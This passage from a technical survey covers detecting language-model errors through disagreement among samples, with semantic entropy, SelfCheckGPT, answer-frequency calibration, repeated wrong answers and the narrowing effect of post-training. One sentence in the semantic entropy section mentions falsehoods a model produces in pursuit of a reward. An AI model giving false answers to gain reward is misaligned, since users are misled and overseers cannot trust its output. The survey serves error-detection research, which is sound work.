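Other researchers search for the missing meanings, then correct the frequencies. In *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024) start from one answer and look for the word whose replacement would change its meaning most. In their example, "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity", replacing "Einstein" with "Schweitzer" changes the meaning, but replacing "proposed" with "introduced" does not.

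The algorithm gives each possible swap three scores, using a second model that judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another:

1. Attribution: how much the original token matters to the meaning. The algorithm compares the answer with itself and calculates which tokens would have to change for the verdict to become "contradiction".
2. Substitution: how far the new token moves the sentence in that direction.
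3. Importance: how probable the language model finds the new token at that point.

It averages the scores and makes the highest-ranked swap. The text before the swap stays, and the language model writes a new ending. The next candidate uses the next swap on the list.

Forcing a token makes the resulting output appear more often than it would in ordinary sampling, so each output needs a weight equal to its probability under the model divided by its probability under the steered procedure. Aichberger and colleagues simplify this ratio to the probability the model gave the forced token. If the model gave "Schweitzer" a probability of 0.02, the resulting output gets a weight of 0.02, compared with 1 for an ordinary sample. The simplification relies on assumptions about which position the algorithm would change, so the weights are approximate.

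On CoQA, ten steered outputs contained 74% more distinct meanings than ten ordinary samples, but the extra meanings hardly improved the detection of wrong answers. With the largest model, OPT with 30 billion parameters, AUROC rose from 0.767 to 0.768. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions and get whole-sentence answers, it rose from 0.864 to 0.927. Diverse beam search did worse than plain sampling on both datasets. The authors left longer outputs, such as summaries, to future work.

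All the alternatives in that method branch from the first answer, so two of them may mean the same thing. In *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, Park and Cho (2025) compare each new output with all the earlier ones as the model writes it. They lower a token's score when it would make the text similar in meaning to an earlier output, then reweight the finished texts.

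Park and Cho warn that the reweighted estimates can vary a lot when the steered distribution is far from the model's own. Suppose steering makes the answers with probabilities 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 equally likely. If three draws produce one of each, the weights recover the original probabilities exactly. But about 30% of the time, three draws miss the first answer, and the improbable answers get all the weight. Park and Cho reduce the variance with a statistical adjustment based on the outputs' probabilities, but no adjustment can add an answer that wasn't drawn.

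### Asking for a list

In *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, Troshin, Saparina and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of generating candidates: sampling them independently, asking for a list in one prompt, and repeatedly showing the model its earlier answers and requesting a new one. In the last two methods, each new answer depends on the ones before it.

They used grade-school maths problems, each with one right answer but several ways to reach it. The results for Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters were:

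| Method | Solutions returned | Average accuracy | Share of word sequences that are distinct | Different final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | 4.90 | 94% | 38.4% | 1.05 |
| List in one pass | 3.58 | 92% | 70.2% | 1.05 |
| One at a time, with earlier answers shown | 4.96 | 73% | 70.1% | 1.25 |

The list nearly doubled the variety of wording with little loss of accuracy. It also contained more varied calculations, but not a greater variety of final answers. The drop to 73% for the one-at-a-time method was unusual, as the other four models scored between 87% and 91% with it. A smaller model trained for reasoning did worse with lists, scoring 73%, compared with 89% with independent samples.

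Of the three methods, only independent sampling gives frequencies that estimate the model's probabilities. If three answers have probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, a request for three different answers would return each of them once. Repeating the request a hundred times wouldn't help, because each answer would appear in all hundred lists. The order might indicate which answer is most probable, but a request for a list is a different prompt from the original question.

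Even independent samples don't represent the model's distribution under common settings. Troshin and colleagues used the developers' recommended temperature of 0.6 and nucleus sampling with p at 0.95. If the three answers were single tokens, that temperature would raise the first answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.98. Nucleus sampling would then discard the other two, so a user who asked a hundred times would get the same answer every time.

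## Disagreement among samples as a sign of error

The second premise of the claim is that a model is wrong more often where its answers vary widely. If a question has one right answer, such as a founding year, and ten samples split four, three and three among three different answers, at most four of them can be right. If nine of the ten agree, as many as nine can be right, though all ten may be wrong. Disagreement therefore limits how accurate the samples can be. How useful it is as a warning depends on how often a model's errors vary from one sample to the next, which only experiments can show.

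### How semantic entropy works

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, revised Kuhn and colleagues' method and tested it more widely, in the journal Nature. The revised method has four steps:

1. Sample. The model answers the question ten times at temperature 1, with nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 and a further limit to the 50 most probable tokens.
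2. Group. A second model compares each answer with the first member of every existing group. The answer joins a group if each of the two entails the other, meaning that if one is true the other must be. Otherwise it starts a new group.
3. Sum. The software adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescales the totals so that they sum to one.
4. Compute the entropy. The formula is −Σ P ln P, where P is the probability of a group.

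The second model, GPT-3.5 in the main tests, receives the question along with the two answers. "Paris" entails nothing on its own, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as the full sentence "The capital of France is Paris."

Step 3 uses the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities as its probability, because their product would make long answers improbable simply for being long. Suppose three samples are "In 1989", "It was founded in 1989" and "In 1999", with means of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The group for 1989 has a total of 1.1, which can't be a probability, so the software divides both groups' totals by their sum, 1.5. This gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and an entropy of 0.58. Farquhar and colleagues concede that this adjustment for length has little theoretical justification, although it works fairly well in practice.

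A simpler version needs no probabilities and uses each group's share of the samples. It performed about as well. For ten founding years split 4, 3 and 3, the entropy is

−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 1.09

and for a split of 9 and 1 it is

−(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.33

A system that warned users whenever the entropy exceeded 0.7 would flag the first question and let the second pass.

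The software can separate answers that belong together or group answers that differ. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered 1 October 1998 and sometimes just 1998. The software put these in separate groups and reported uncertainty, although the difference didn't matter. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, OATML, the Oxford research group behind the paper, describes the opposite mistake, in which the software treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which organ encephalitis inflames. The group estimates that the method takes roughly ten times as much computation as producing a single answer, since the software has to compare the samples as well as generate them.

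### The test on short answers

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models from 2023: LLaMA 2 Chat (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon Instruct (7 and 40 billion) and Mistral Instruct (7 billion). They took 400 test questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia (TriviaQA), general knowledge (SQuAD), life sciences (BioASQ), real Google searches (NQ-Open) and school maths (SVAMP). The models answered in one sentence, without the reference passages that some of the datasets supply, because they made too few mistakes to study when given the passages. To judge correctness, the researchers used a separate answer generated at a temperature of 0.1.

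Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the results were:

| Detector | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Ten samples, grouped by meaning | 0.790 |
| P(True) | The model's own probability that its answer is true, after it sees its samples and some marked examples | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping | Ten samples, each counted as different | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | A classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

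The first and third rows use the same samples, so the ten-point gain comes from grouping by meaning. Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 across models of different sizes and makes.

The second test measured accuracy after the system refused the most uncertain questions. For example, suppose a system would answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. If it refuses 20, including 15 it would have gotten wrong, it gets 55 of the remaining 80 right, and its accuracy rises from 60% to 69%. Farquhar and colleagues averaged this accuracy over all refusal rates, and semantic entropy again scored higher than the other detectors.

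Farquhar and colleagues expect to detect only confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that a different random seed would have changed them. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D. The method is not meant to catch misconceptions learned from training data, systematic failures of reasoning, or falsehoods that a model produces in pursuit of a reward, because the model may repeat them every time. The AUROC of 0.790 counts those errors too, so Farquhar and colleagues treat it as a lower limit on how well they detect confabulations. But 0.790 is the relevant figure for a user who wants to know whether an answer is true, because that user faces all of these errors.

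*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer open models and separated wrong answers that varied across samples from those that most samples repeated. Disagreement had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96 for the varied errors and 0.34 to 0.55 for the repeated ones, although part of that gap results from sorting the errors by agreement.

### Checking long texts

Two biographies of the same person will almost never mean exactly the same thing, so grouping whole texts by meaning reveals little. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) instead generates a passage, generates several more from the same prompt, and scores each sentence of the first by how well the others support it. The survey *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) lists the ways of scoring support: similarity of wording, agreement on questions about the passage, the frequency of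 word sequences, a model trained to recognize contradictions, and a prompt that asks a language model directly. With the last method, if a sentence says that a politician was born in 1952 and four of five other passages don't support it, the sentence scores 0.8.

SelfCheckGPT tests this method on 238 passages by GPT-3, most of them about people with Wikipedia entries. The method found false sentences better than the alternatives it was compared with, including some that use the model's token probabilities, and it also ranked whole passages by factuality. The prompt version was clearly the best, but it takes a lot of computation, since checking a passage of 20 sentences against ten other passages requires 200 judgements. SelfCheckGPT also notes that one sentence may contain both true and false statements.

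Another weakness is that a passage can fail to support a sentence merely because it covers something else. Farquhar and colleagues had this problem when they regenerated individual sentences of a biography: one version described the person's family and the next the person's profession. They solved it by turning the text into short questions. A language model splits the biography into single claims and, for each claim, writes six questions that the claim might answer. The original model then answers each question three times. The software computes the semantic entropy of those three answers and the original claim, and averages the result over the six questions. If one of the four answers differs from the rest, the entropy for that question is 0.56, and if all four differ it is 1.39.

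One test of semantic entropy used GPT-4 biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. Of the 150 claims, 45 were false. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than P(True) or asking GPT-4 directly whether the claim was likely to be true. It also left the most accurate set of claims until 20% of all claims had been rejected, after which P(True) did slightly better. The main source of error was poorly targeted questions. The procedure also takes a lot of computation, since it generates 18 new answers per claim, or 2,700 for the whole test.

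### Answer frequency as confidence

A simpler signal is the share of samples that give the most common answer. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this signal in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, which introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. They asked models each question 100 times at temperature 1 and compared how often the top answer appeared with how often it was right. Accuracy rose with frequency in every model they tested. For o1-preview, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time, frequency roughly matched accuracy, so an answer that appeared in 70% of samples was right about 70% of the time. Larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones. When asked to state their confidence instead, the models consistently overstated it.

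That result is now two years old, and models released since then don't match it. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, asked five commercial models each question 50 times and had GPT-5.4 group the answers by meaning. They sorted the questions into ten bins by the frequency of the top answer, and averaged the gap between frequency and accuracy across the bins. On SimpleQA the results were:

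| Model | Accuracy | Average gap, frequency | Average gap, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.336 | 0.179 | 0.515 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.482 | 0.345 | 0.203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.609 | 0.172 | 0.377 |
| Grok 4.20, non-reasoning | 0.229 | 0.349 | 0.606 |
| Mistral Large | 0.260 | 0.512 | 0.602 |

The most common answer from Claude Opus 4.6 appeared in 83.5% of its samples on average but was correct for only 48.2% of questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the gaps between frequency and accuracy ranged from 0.44 to 0.67. Frequency was still a better guide to correctness than stated confidence for 12 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset.

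Part of the gap could come from choosing the winner and measuring it on the same samples. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the more common one will make up 62% of ten samples on average, although its probability is only 50%. To avoid this, Wang, Xiao and colleagues chose the top answer from half the samples and measured its frequency in the other half, which produced the figures in the table. The correction never lowered the gap by more than two percentage points, so most of the gap comes from the models. The contrast with the 2024 result is less certain because Wei and colleagues matched answers as strings, which counts two wordings of the same answer separately and so lowers its frequency.

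Agreement among samples could overstate accuracy and still be higher for answers that are more likely to be correct. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this with 265,000 samples that 53 members of a graduate course drew from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, 50 per question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options per question, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers below 1,000. The rank correlation between agreement and whether the majority answer was correct was positive in every setting but weak, at 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME. Agreement may predict correctness better on AIME because wrong guesses often coincide when there are four possible answers but rarely when there are a thousand.

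Ding's figures also show how much accuracy would improve if a model refused questions on which its samples disagreed too much. The largest model, GPT-4.1, had at least 80% agreement on 77% of the GPQA cases. Accepting only those would have raised its accuracy from 48% to 52%, which is hardly worth refusing the other 23%. For GPT-4.1 mini with instructions to reason step by step, the same rule would have kept 59% of the cases and raised accuracy from 58% to 72%. The benefit of a threshold can therefore vary greatly between models, so a developer has to test it on the model in question.

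### Detection benchmarks in 2026

Farquhar and colleagues compared semantic entropy with three alternatives. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, with the same generated answers for all of them. The sampling-based detectors had five samples each, and GPT-4o-mini marked the answers as correct or hallucinated. On question answering, averaged over eight datasets, selected AUROC scores were:

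| Detector | Llama 3.1, 8B | Llama 3.2, 3B | Qwen3, 8B | Qwen3, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| SelfCheckGPT, contradiction model | 0.737 | 0.698 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
| Perplexity of the answer | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.716 | 0.685 | 0.769 | 0.739 |
| SAPLMA, a classifier trained on internal states | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |

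Semantic entropy's score here is far below the 0.790 in the Nature paper. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because this test used half as many samples, different models, and some questions that were multiple-choice or had passages attached. Still, the gap shows that the earlier result does not necessarily hold in a new setting.

The perplexity results are the hardest to reconcile with the claim that many candidates are needed. Perplexity measures how improbable an answer's tokens were on average, and computing it requires no other samples. On question answering, it did better than every sampling-based detector in the benchmark with all four models, although its lead over one version of SelfCheckGPT was negligible with the smaller Llama. Trained classifiers did better still, but they learned from graded answers to questions in the same datasets. In the Nature paper, the trained classifier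 did worse when the test questions came from a different dataset from the training questions.

Multiple samples helped more on mathematics, where at least one sampling-based detector beat perplexity with each of the four models. Semantic entropy did not, scoring 0.51 to 0.62, while a plain comparison of wording scored 0.69 to 0.82. Semantic entropy probably did poorly because the models wrote out their working, and two long solutions seldom entail each other even when they reach the same number. The maths problems included SVAMP, for which Farquhar and colleagues had asked for one-sentence answers. On summaries of news articles, semantic entropy scored at most 0.56, close to guessing, and SelfCheckGPT with the contradiction model scored 0.59 to 0.70.

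Newer variants have higher reported scores on familiar benchmarks. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi, 2026) adjusts the entropy for how spread out the answers in each group are, and reports a score of 0.88 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.65 for token entropy. But TriviaQA consists of short questions with one right answer, and this kind of detector works best on such questions.

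### Spread without error

Wei and colleagues tried to limit SimpleQA to questions with one correct answer. They rejected "where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet", because both Chicago and the name of a law firm would be right, and required "which city" or "which company" instead. A second person answered every question independently, and only questions with matching answers were kept. Even so, they estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty. One asked when John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at an exhibition, but it was shown in both 2014 and 2015. A model that answered 2014 half the time and 2015 the other half would look unsure, even though every answer was correct.

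Ordinary prompts aren't screened this way. If a model is asked for a pancake recipe ten times and gives ten different ones, each forms its own group and the entropy is 2.30, the maximum for ten samples, even though all ten may be free of errors. The claim at the start of this section that at most four samples can be right in a 4, 3, 3 split holds only if the question has a single right answer. Agreement doesn't guarantee truth either, since *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out that the entropy is zero when every sample repeats the same wrong answer.

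Answers can also differ without conflicting. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) gives the example of "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century". The first implies the second but not the other way round, so semantic entropy puts them in separate groups, which raises the measured uncertainty even though the answers are compatible.

Goloburda and colleagues measured how much this matters. They rewrote each of 539 questions in three forms, and people checked the rewrites. The first form had a single right answer. The second asked for any one of several right answers, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third left out information needed to answer, so the only correct response was to ask for clarification. Five models, from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4.1, answered the questions, and 16 detectors ranked the answers by uncertainty. As in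 the tests of weighted beams, the score runs from 0 for rejecting answers at random to 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Questions | Semantic entropy | Probability of the answer | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer | 0.589 | 0.580 | 0.611 |
| Several right answers | 0.429 | 0.417 | 0.262 |
| One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions | 0.444 | 0.438 | 0.422 |
| All three forms | 0.425 | 0.415 | 0.319 |

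Every detector did worse on questions with several right answers. Semantic entropy lost about a quarter of its score, but it stayed well above zero and was the best of the 16 on these questions. Having several right answers therefore weakens the signal without destroying it, at least for short factual questions. A request for a recipe or a story has far more acceptable answers than a question about two factions. In the second column, the probability of one answer did almost as well as the entropy of a whole set, as in the detection benchmark.

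Goloburda and colleagues report that when a question has several right answers, samples vary and a correct answer looks doubtful. They report the opposite failure for ambiguous questions, where an answer can seem reliable because every sample makes the same unstated assumption. For instance, a model may always take "the championship" to mean American football and name the same winner every time, although the user meant something else.

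A 2025 study by Yang and colleagues found that the probability of the top answer falls as the number of valid answers grows, while the combined probability of the valid answers stays about the same. A detector could therefore measure the model's confidence by adding up the probabilities of all the valid answers, but anyone who already had a list of those answers would not need the detector.

### Separating missing knowledge from ambiguity

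One reply to the objection is to clarify the question before measuring disagreement. A model writes several more specific versions of the question, answers each version several times, and the software splits the entropy into two parts:

H(A) = [H(A) − Σ p(z) H(A | z)] + Σ p(z) H(A | z)

H(A) is the entropy of all the answers together, z is one version of the question, p(z) is its weight, and H(A | z) is the entropy of the answers to that version. The bracketed term measures disagreement between versions, which represents ambiguity. The last term measures disagreement within versions, which represents missing knowledge. Suppose a question has two equally likely readings and the model gives a different firm answer to each. The total entropy is 0.69, all of it in the bracketed term. If the model instead guesses evenly between the same two answers under either reading, the total is still 0.69,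 but all of it is in the last term.

Nahum and colleagues object to measuring ambiguity through answers, because the answers either repeat what the list of readings already showed or mislead. For example, a model that knows nothing about the subject may guess the same name for every reading, which hides the ambiguity, or guess at random, which can exaggerate it. Nahum and colleagues therefore estimate ambiguity from the plausible readings alone, which also avoids generating answers to a question that the system may send back to the user. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) notes that detectors degrade significantly on ambiguous queries, but that methods based on several clarifications or several models are too slow for answering medical questions in real time.

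*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that uncertainty scores predict errors better when combined with information on whether the question is ambiguous. A high score for a clear question is a stronger sign of error than the same score for an ambiguous one. However, the method has to learn from questions already labelled as ambiguous or clear, and such labels don't exist in every field.

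Another reply is to check claims one at a time, as in the biography test. Asking about a single point deals with texts that vary because they cover different things, but it helps less when the question has several right answers. Farquhar and colleagues' instructions for writing questions rule out yes-or-no questions and any mention of the fact being tested. For a true claim that a woman was a chemist, the question might be "What was her profession?" If she also taught, "chemist" and "teacher" would both be right, yet the variation would still raise the entropy. Asking the model whether one particular answer is true avoids this problem, because the existence of other right answers doesn't matter. This method was weak in the biography test, but it did better than semantic entropy on question answering with all four models in the OpenHalDet benchmark. Farquhar and colleagues had noticed that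 P(True), a more elaborate version of the same idea, seemed to work better with larger models.

In 2024, Yadkori and colleagues proposed using repeated prompting to distinguish a model's lack of knowledge from a question's having several right answers. They reasoned that an answer placed in the prompt should change the model's output more when the model lacks the knowledge than when the question has several right answers. Suppose a model asked for a founding year gives each of two years half the time, but repeats whichever year the prompt mentions 90% of the time. Suppose also that, when asked for a desert animal, it answers "camel" half the time and "fennec fox" half the time, and that mentioning either animal in the prompt doesn't change this. The entropy of a single answer is 0.69 in both cases. Mutual information, which measures how much one answer reveals about the next, is 0.37 for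 the years and 0 for the animals.

The distinction depends on the model responding to the earlier answer as expected. If the prompt mentions a camel, a model may name a different animal for variety, which would register as missing knowledge. If the model gives the same false founding year whatever the prompt contains, the mutual information would be 0, as it would for a fact the model knows.

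## Wrong answers that every sample repeats, and the effect of post-training

When a model gives the same false founding year in all ten samples, a detector that relies on disagreement between samples does not flag the answer. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls this a self-consistent error. The paper classifies a wrong greedy output as a self-consistent error if 15 further samples at temperature 0.5 all have the same meaning as that output, and as an inconsistent error if even one differs.

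Tan and colleagues tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. They counted self-consistent errors, which every sample repeats, and inconsistent errors, which vary between samples. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Disagreement between samples therefore reveals a smaller share of larger models' errors. The cause is unclear, but Tan and colleagues suggest widespread misconceptions in the training data or biases from supervised training.

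### How detectors do on repeated errors

They then tested detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In one version of the test, all the wrong answers were inconsistent errors. In the other, the same number of wrong answers were all self-consistent. Across the four models and two datasets, AUROC ranged as follows:

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
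| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier on internal states, trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Classifier on internal states, trained on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

The low AUROC scores for semantic entropy follow largely from the definition of a self-consistent error. Such an error has zero entropy, and no right answer can have less. If a share c of the right answers also have zero entropy, they tie with the error, and AUROC counts each tie as half a win, so the score is c/2. That gives 0.45 when 90% of right answers have zero entropy, and at most 0.5. Two of the eight scores are slightly above 0.5, probably because the detector's ten samples sometimes included a stray answer that the 15 sorting samples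 did not.

The other detectors don't measure disagreement, so the definition doesn't by itself lower their scores. Their scores still fell, which suggests that a repeated error also resembles a right answer in its token probabilities and partly in the model's internal states.

### How common repeated errors are

How much this matters depends on the share of errors that are self-consistent. If s is that share, a detector's AUROC over all errors is a weighted average of its scores on the two kinds:

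AUROC = (1 − s) × A₁ + s × A₂

where A₁ is the score on inconsistent errors and A₂ the score on self-consistent ones, both measured against the same right answers. With scores of 0.90 and 0.45, the overall figure is 0.85 if 12% of errors are self-consistent and 0.675 if half of them are.

Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, drew ten answers per question from Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on the SQuAD dataset. For about 12% of the hallucinations, all ten answers were identical. In their accuracy test, the model answered only 27% of SQuAD questions correctly. If both rates apply to the same questions, about nine questions in a hundred get the same wrong answer ten times, and at most 27 get the same right answer ten times. At least about a quarter of the unanimous answers would then be wrong.

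The share also depends on the sampling settings. Suppose a model gives a wrong one-token answer a probability of 0.80 and the right one 0.20. At temperature 1, all 15 samples would be wrong only 3.5% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.94, and all 15 would be wrong 40% of the time. Some of the errors that Tan and colleagues classify as self-consistent would therefore vary across samples at a higher temperature. On the other hand, counting only identical strings misses errors that the model repeats in different words.

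Li and colleagues used a model from 2024, but the calibration results in the previous section allow a rough estimate for a more recent one. On SimpleQA, the most common answer from Claude Opus 4.6 made up 83.5% of its samples on average and was right for 48.2% of questions. Even if every right answer was unanimous, the wrong ones must have made up at least (0.835 − 0.482)/0.518, or 68%, of the samples for those questions on average. This shows that a strong model can repeat the same wrong answer in most of its samples, although it isn't a count of self-consistent errors.

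In long texts, one error can make the next ones look more certain. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) examined runs of consecutive false claims in long answers by four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for the later claims in a run than for the first one, and there were nearly four times as many later claims as first ones. For example, once a biography has given someone the wrong profession, a matching employer and matching awards become more likely, so samples that continue from that text will tend to agree. Asking about each claim separately, without the earlier text, may reduce this effect.

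### How post-training narrows the distribution

Developers usually begin post-training with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Next, they use preference training, in which raters compare pairs of answers and the model learns to make the preferred kind more probable, often through direct preference optimization (DPO). Some then add reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers software can check.

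Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, give the standard formula for the ideal result of preference training:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

Here π_ref is the model before this stage, r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to π_ref. In the company example, the three years had probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. If β is 0.1 and the reward for 1989 is 0.2 higher than for the other two years, its weight relative to theirs is multiplied by e², or about 7.4. The probabilities become 0.83, 0.10 and 0.07, although the model has learned nothing about the company.

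Raters could produce such a difference without knowing the answer. Skobelev and colleagues cite evidence that raters favour answers that the base model finds likely, even among answers that are equally correct. If the reward is α ln π_ref, the formula gives

π* ∝ π_ref^(1 + α/β)

which is the same as sampling from the earlier model at a temperature of β/(α + β). With α three times as large as β, that temperature is 0.25, and the years have probabilities of 0.58, 0.34 and 0.09. In effect, training has permanently turned the temperature down.

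### Measuring the loss of spread

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) measured how often ten samples at temperature 1 all fall into one group. This happened on 40% of TruthfulQA's 790 questions. On the first 200 questions, the share was 1.0% for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for the post-trained version, while the average number of groups fell from 9.3 to 3.6. When all the samples fall into one group, semantic entropy is zero whether the answer is right or wrong, so it can't rank such questions.

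Other post-trained models lost much less. The share was 5.5% for Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, 1.0% for Mistral with 7 billion, and 0.5% for Tülu 3, a post-trained Llama with 8 billion. Knowing that a model was post-trained therefore does not reliably predict how much spread it has left, and Liu advises measuring it for each model and task.

The percentages depend heavily on how the software groups answers. Liu's main method ignores meaning and compares pairs of adjacent characters, grouping two answers if they share at least 40% of the pairs that occur in either one. "Founded in 1989" and "founded in 1999" contradict each other, but they share 12 of 15 pairs and so go in the same group. The method could therefore show perfect agreement when a model is guessing between years.

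Comparing answers by their embeddings, which represent meaning as numbers, put them all in one group for 79% of the questions. Entailment models, which semantic entropy normally uses, did so for only 6% to 9% of the 200-question subset, compared with 28.5% when answers were compared by character pairs. Liu argues that entailment is too strict because it separates answers that make the same point with different details. In one example, all ten answers said that swallowed watermelon seeds pass harmlessly through the body, but they added different details.

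The checks of the embedding method raise doubts about it. For 50 questions answered by the Mistral model, raising the similarity threshold from 0.85 to 0.90 cut the share from 78% to 14%. Measured by character pairs, the same model's share was only 1.0% on 200 questions. For the full set of 790 questions, Liu reports that raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 increased the share from 60% to 92%. A stricter threshold can split groups but never merge them, so the figures for the full set can't be right as described.

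The length limit also affects how often all the sampled answers to a question fall into a single group. When answers were grouped by character pairs, this happened for 32% of 50 questions with a limit of 40 tokens, and for 8% with a limit of 200. Part of that drop occurs because longer texts have more room to differ in wording.

The comparison between the two versions of Qwen3 is the most reliable result because it uses the same method and questions for both. The difference may partly reflect more uniform wording rather than fewer distinct meanings. The figures of 40% and 79% depend too much on the method to estimate how often a model repeats one meaning. They also combine right and wrong answers, so they don't give the share of errors that are self-consistent. Liu tested only models with at most 14 billion parameters and ran them with compressed weights.

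### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

A model whose samples vary little may still have information about the wider distribution. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o explicitly which distribution to sample from. When told to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, the model answered A in all 200 calls. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls.

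Raising the temperature can't fix this. On some tasks, the scores of the two leading tokens differed by more than 14 before the softmax, which makes the first over a million times as probable as the second. A 70/30 split between them would require a temperature of about 17, but the interface allows at most 2.

GPT-4o did far better when asked to describe the distribution than when asked to sample from it. Jang and colleagues measure error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Always answering A, for example, is 0.3 away from the 70/30 target. Over five tasks, the average distance was 0.52 for sampling and 0.03 for describing. The low error for describing is unsurprising, since the instructions had already specified the target.

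Opinion surveys were a better test because the model had to supply the distribution itself. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and had the model answer each one as 100 different people, described by characteristics such as age, race, income and party. The pooled answers were 0.46 away from the real survey results, compared with 0.22 when the model was asked directly for the distribution of answers. In a further test with 50 repeated calls, the model gave the same answer every time for 57% of the combinations of person and question.

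The model had usable information about how opinions vary, but sampling did not reveal it. However, this information is about other people's opinions, and a model could describe those well without being able to identify which of its own beliefs are doubtful. Jang and colleagues exclude factual recall from the scope of their findings.

### The one-word census

Narrow output is also common in newer and larger systems. For *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1, to name one member of each of 95 categories and to "pick a word". Each model received each prompt eight times. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for a tree, and "hammer" 95% for a tool. When asked to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

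People's answers vary more than the models'. In older studies that asked American students to list members of a category, 31% named oak as their first tree. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories that Parikh could compare, though the students wrote lists and the models gave one word.

Naming an oak isn't an error, so the census measures variety rather than missing knowledge. But it complicates the earlier objection that questions with several right answers make a model look uncertain, because a model that always says "oak" has zero entropy on such a question. Post-training can therefore remove misleading signs of uncertainty as well as accurate ones.

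Anyone using these services to estimate uncertainty may not be able to control the sampling. When Parikh repeated the census with the temperature set to zero, 47 of the 105 services showed no drop in variation, including those for every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on.

### Which stage of training is responsible

All three studies also compared models from successive stages of post-training. In the table below, Liu measures the share of questions whose answers form a single group, Jang and colleagues measure the distance from the requested distribution, and Parikh measures the entropy of one-word answers. When answers become less varied, the first two measures rise and the third falls.

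| Model family | Measure | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B to Zephyr | One group | 0.0% | 1.5% | 4.0% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B to Tülu 3 | One group | 0.0% | 0.0% | – | 0.5% |
| OLMo 2 | Distance | 0.236 | 0.321 | 0.411 | 0.442 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Entropy | 3.19 | 1.35 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B to Tülu 3 | Entropy | 3.92 | 2.93 | 2.88 | 3.00 |

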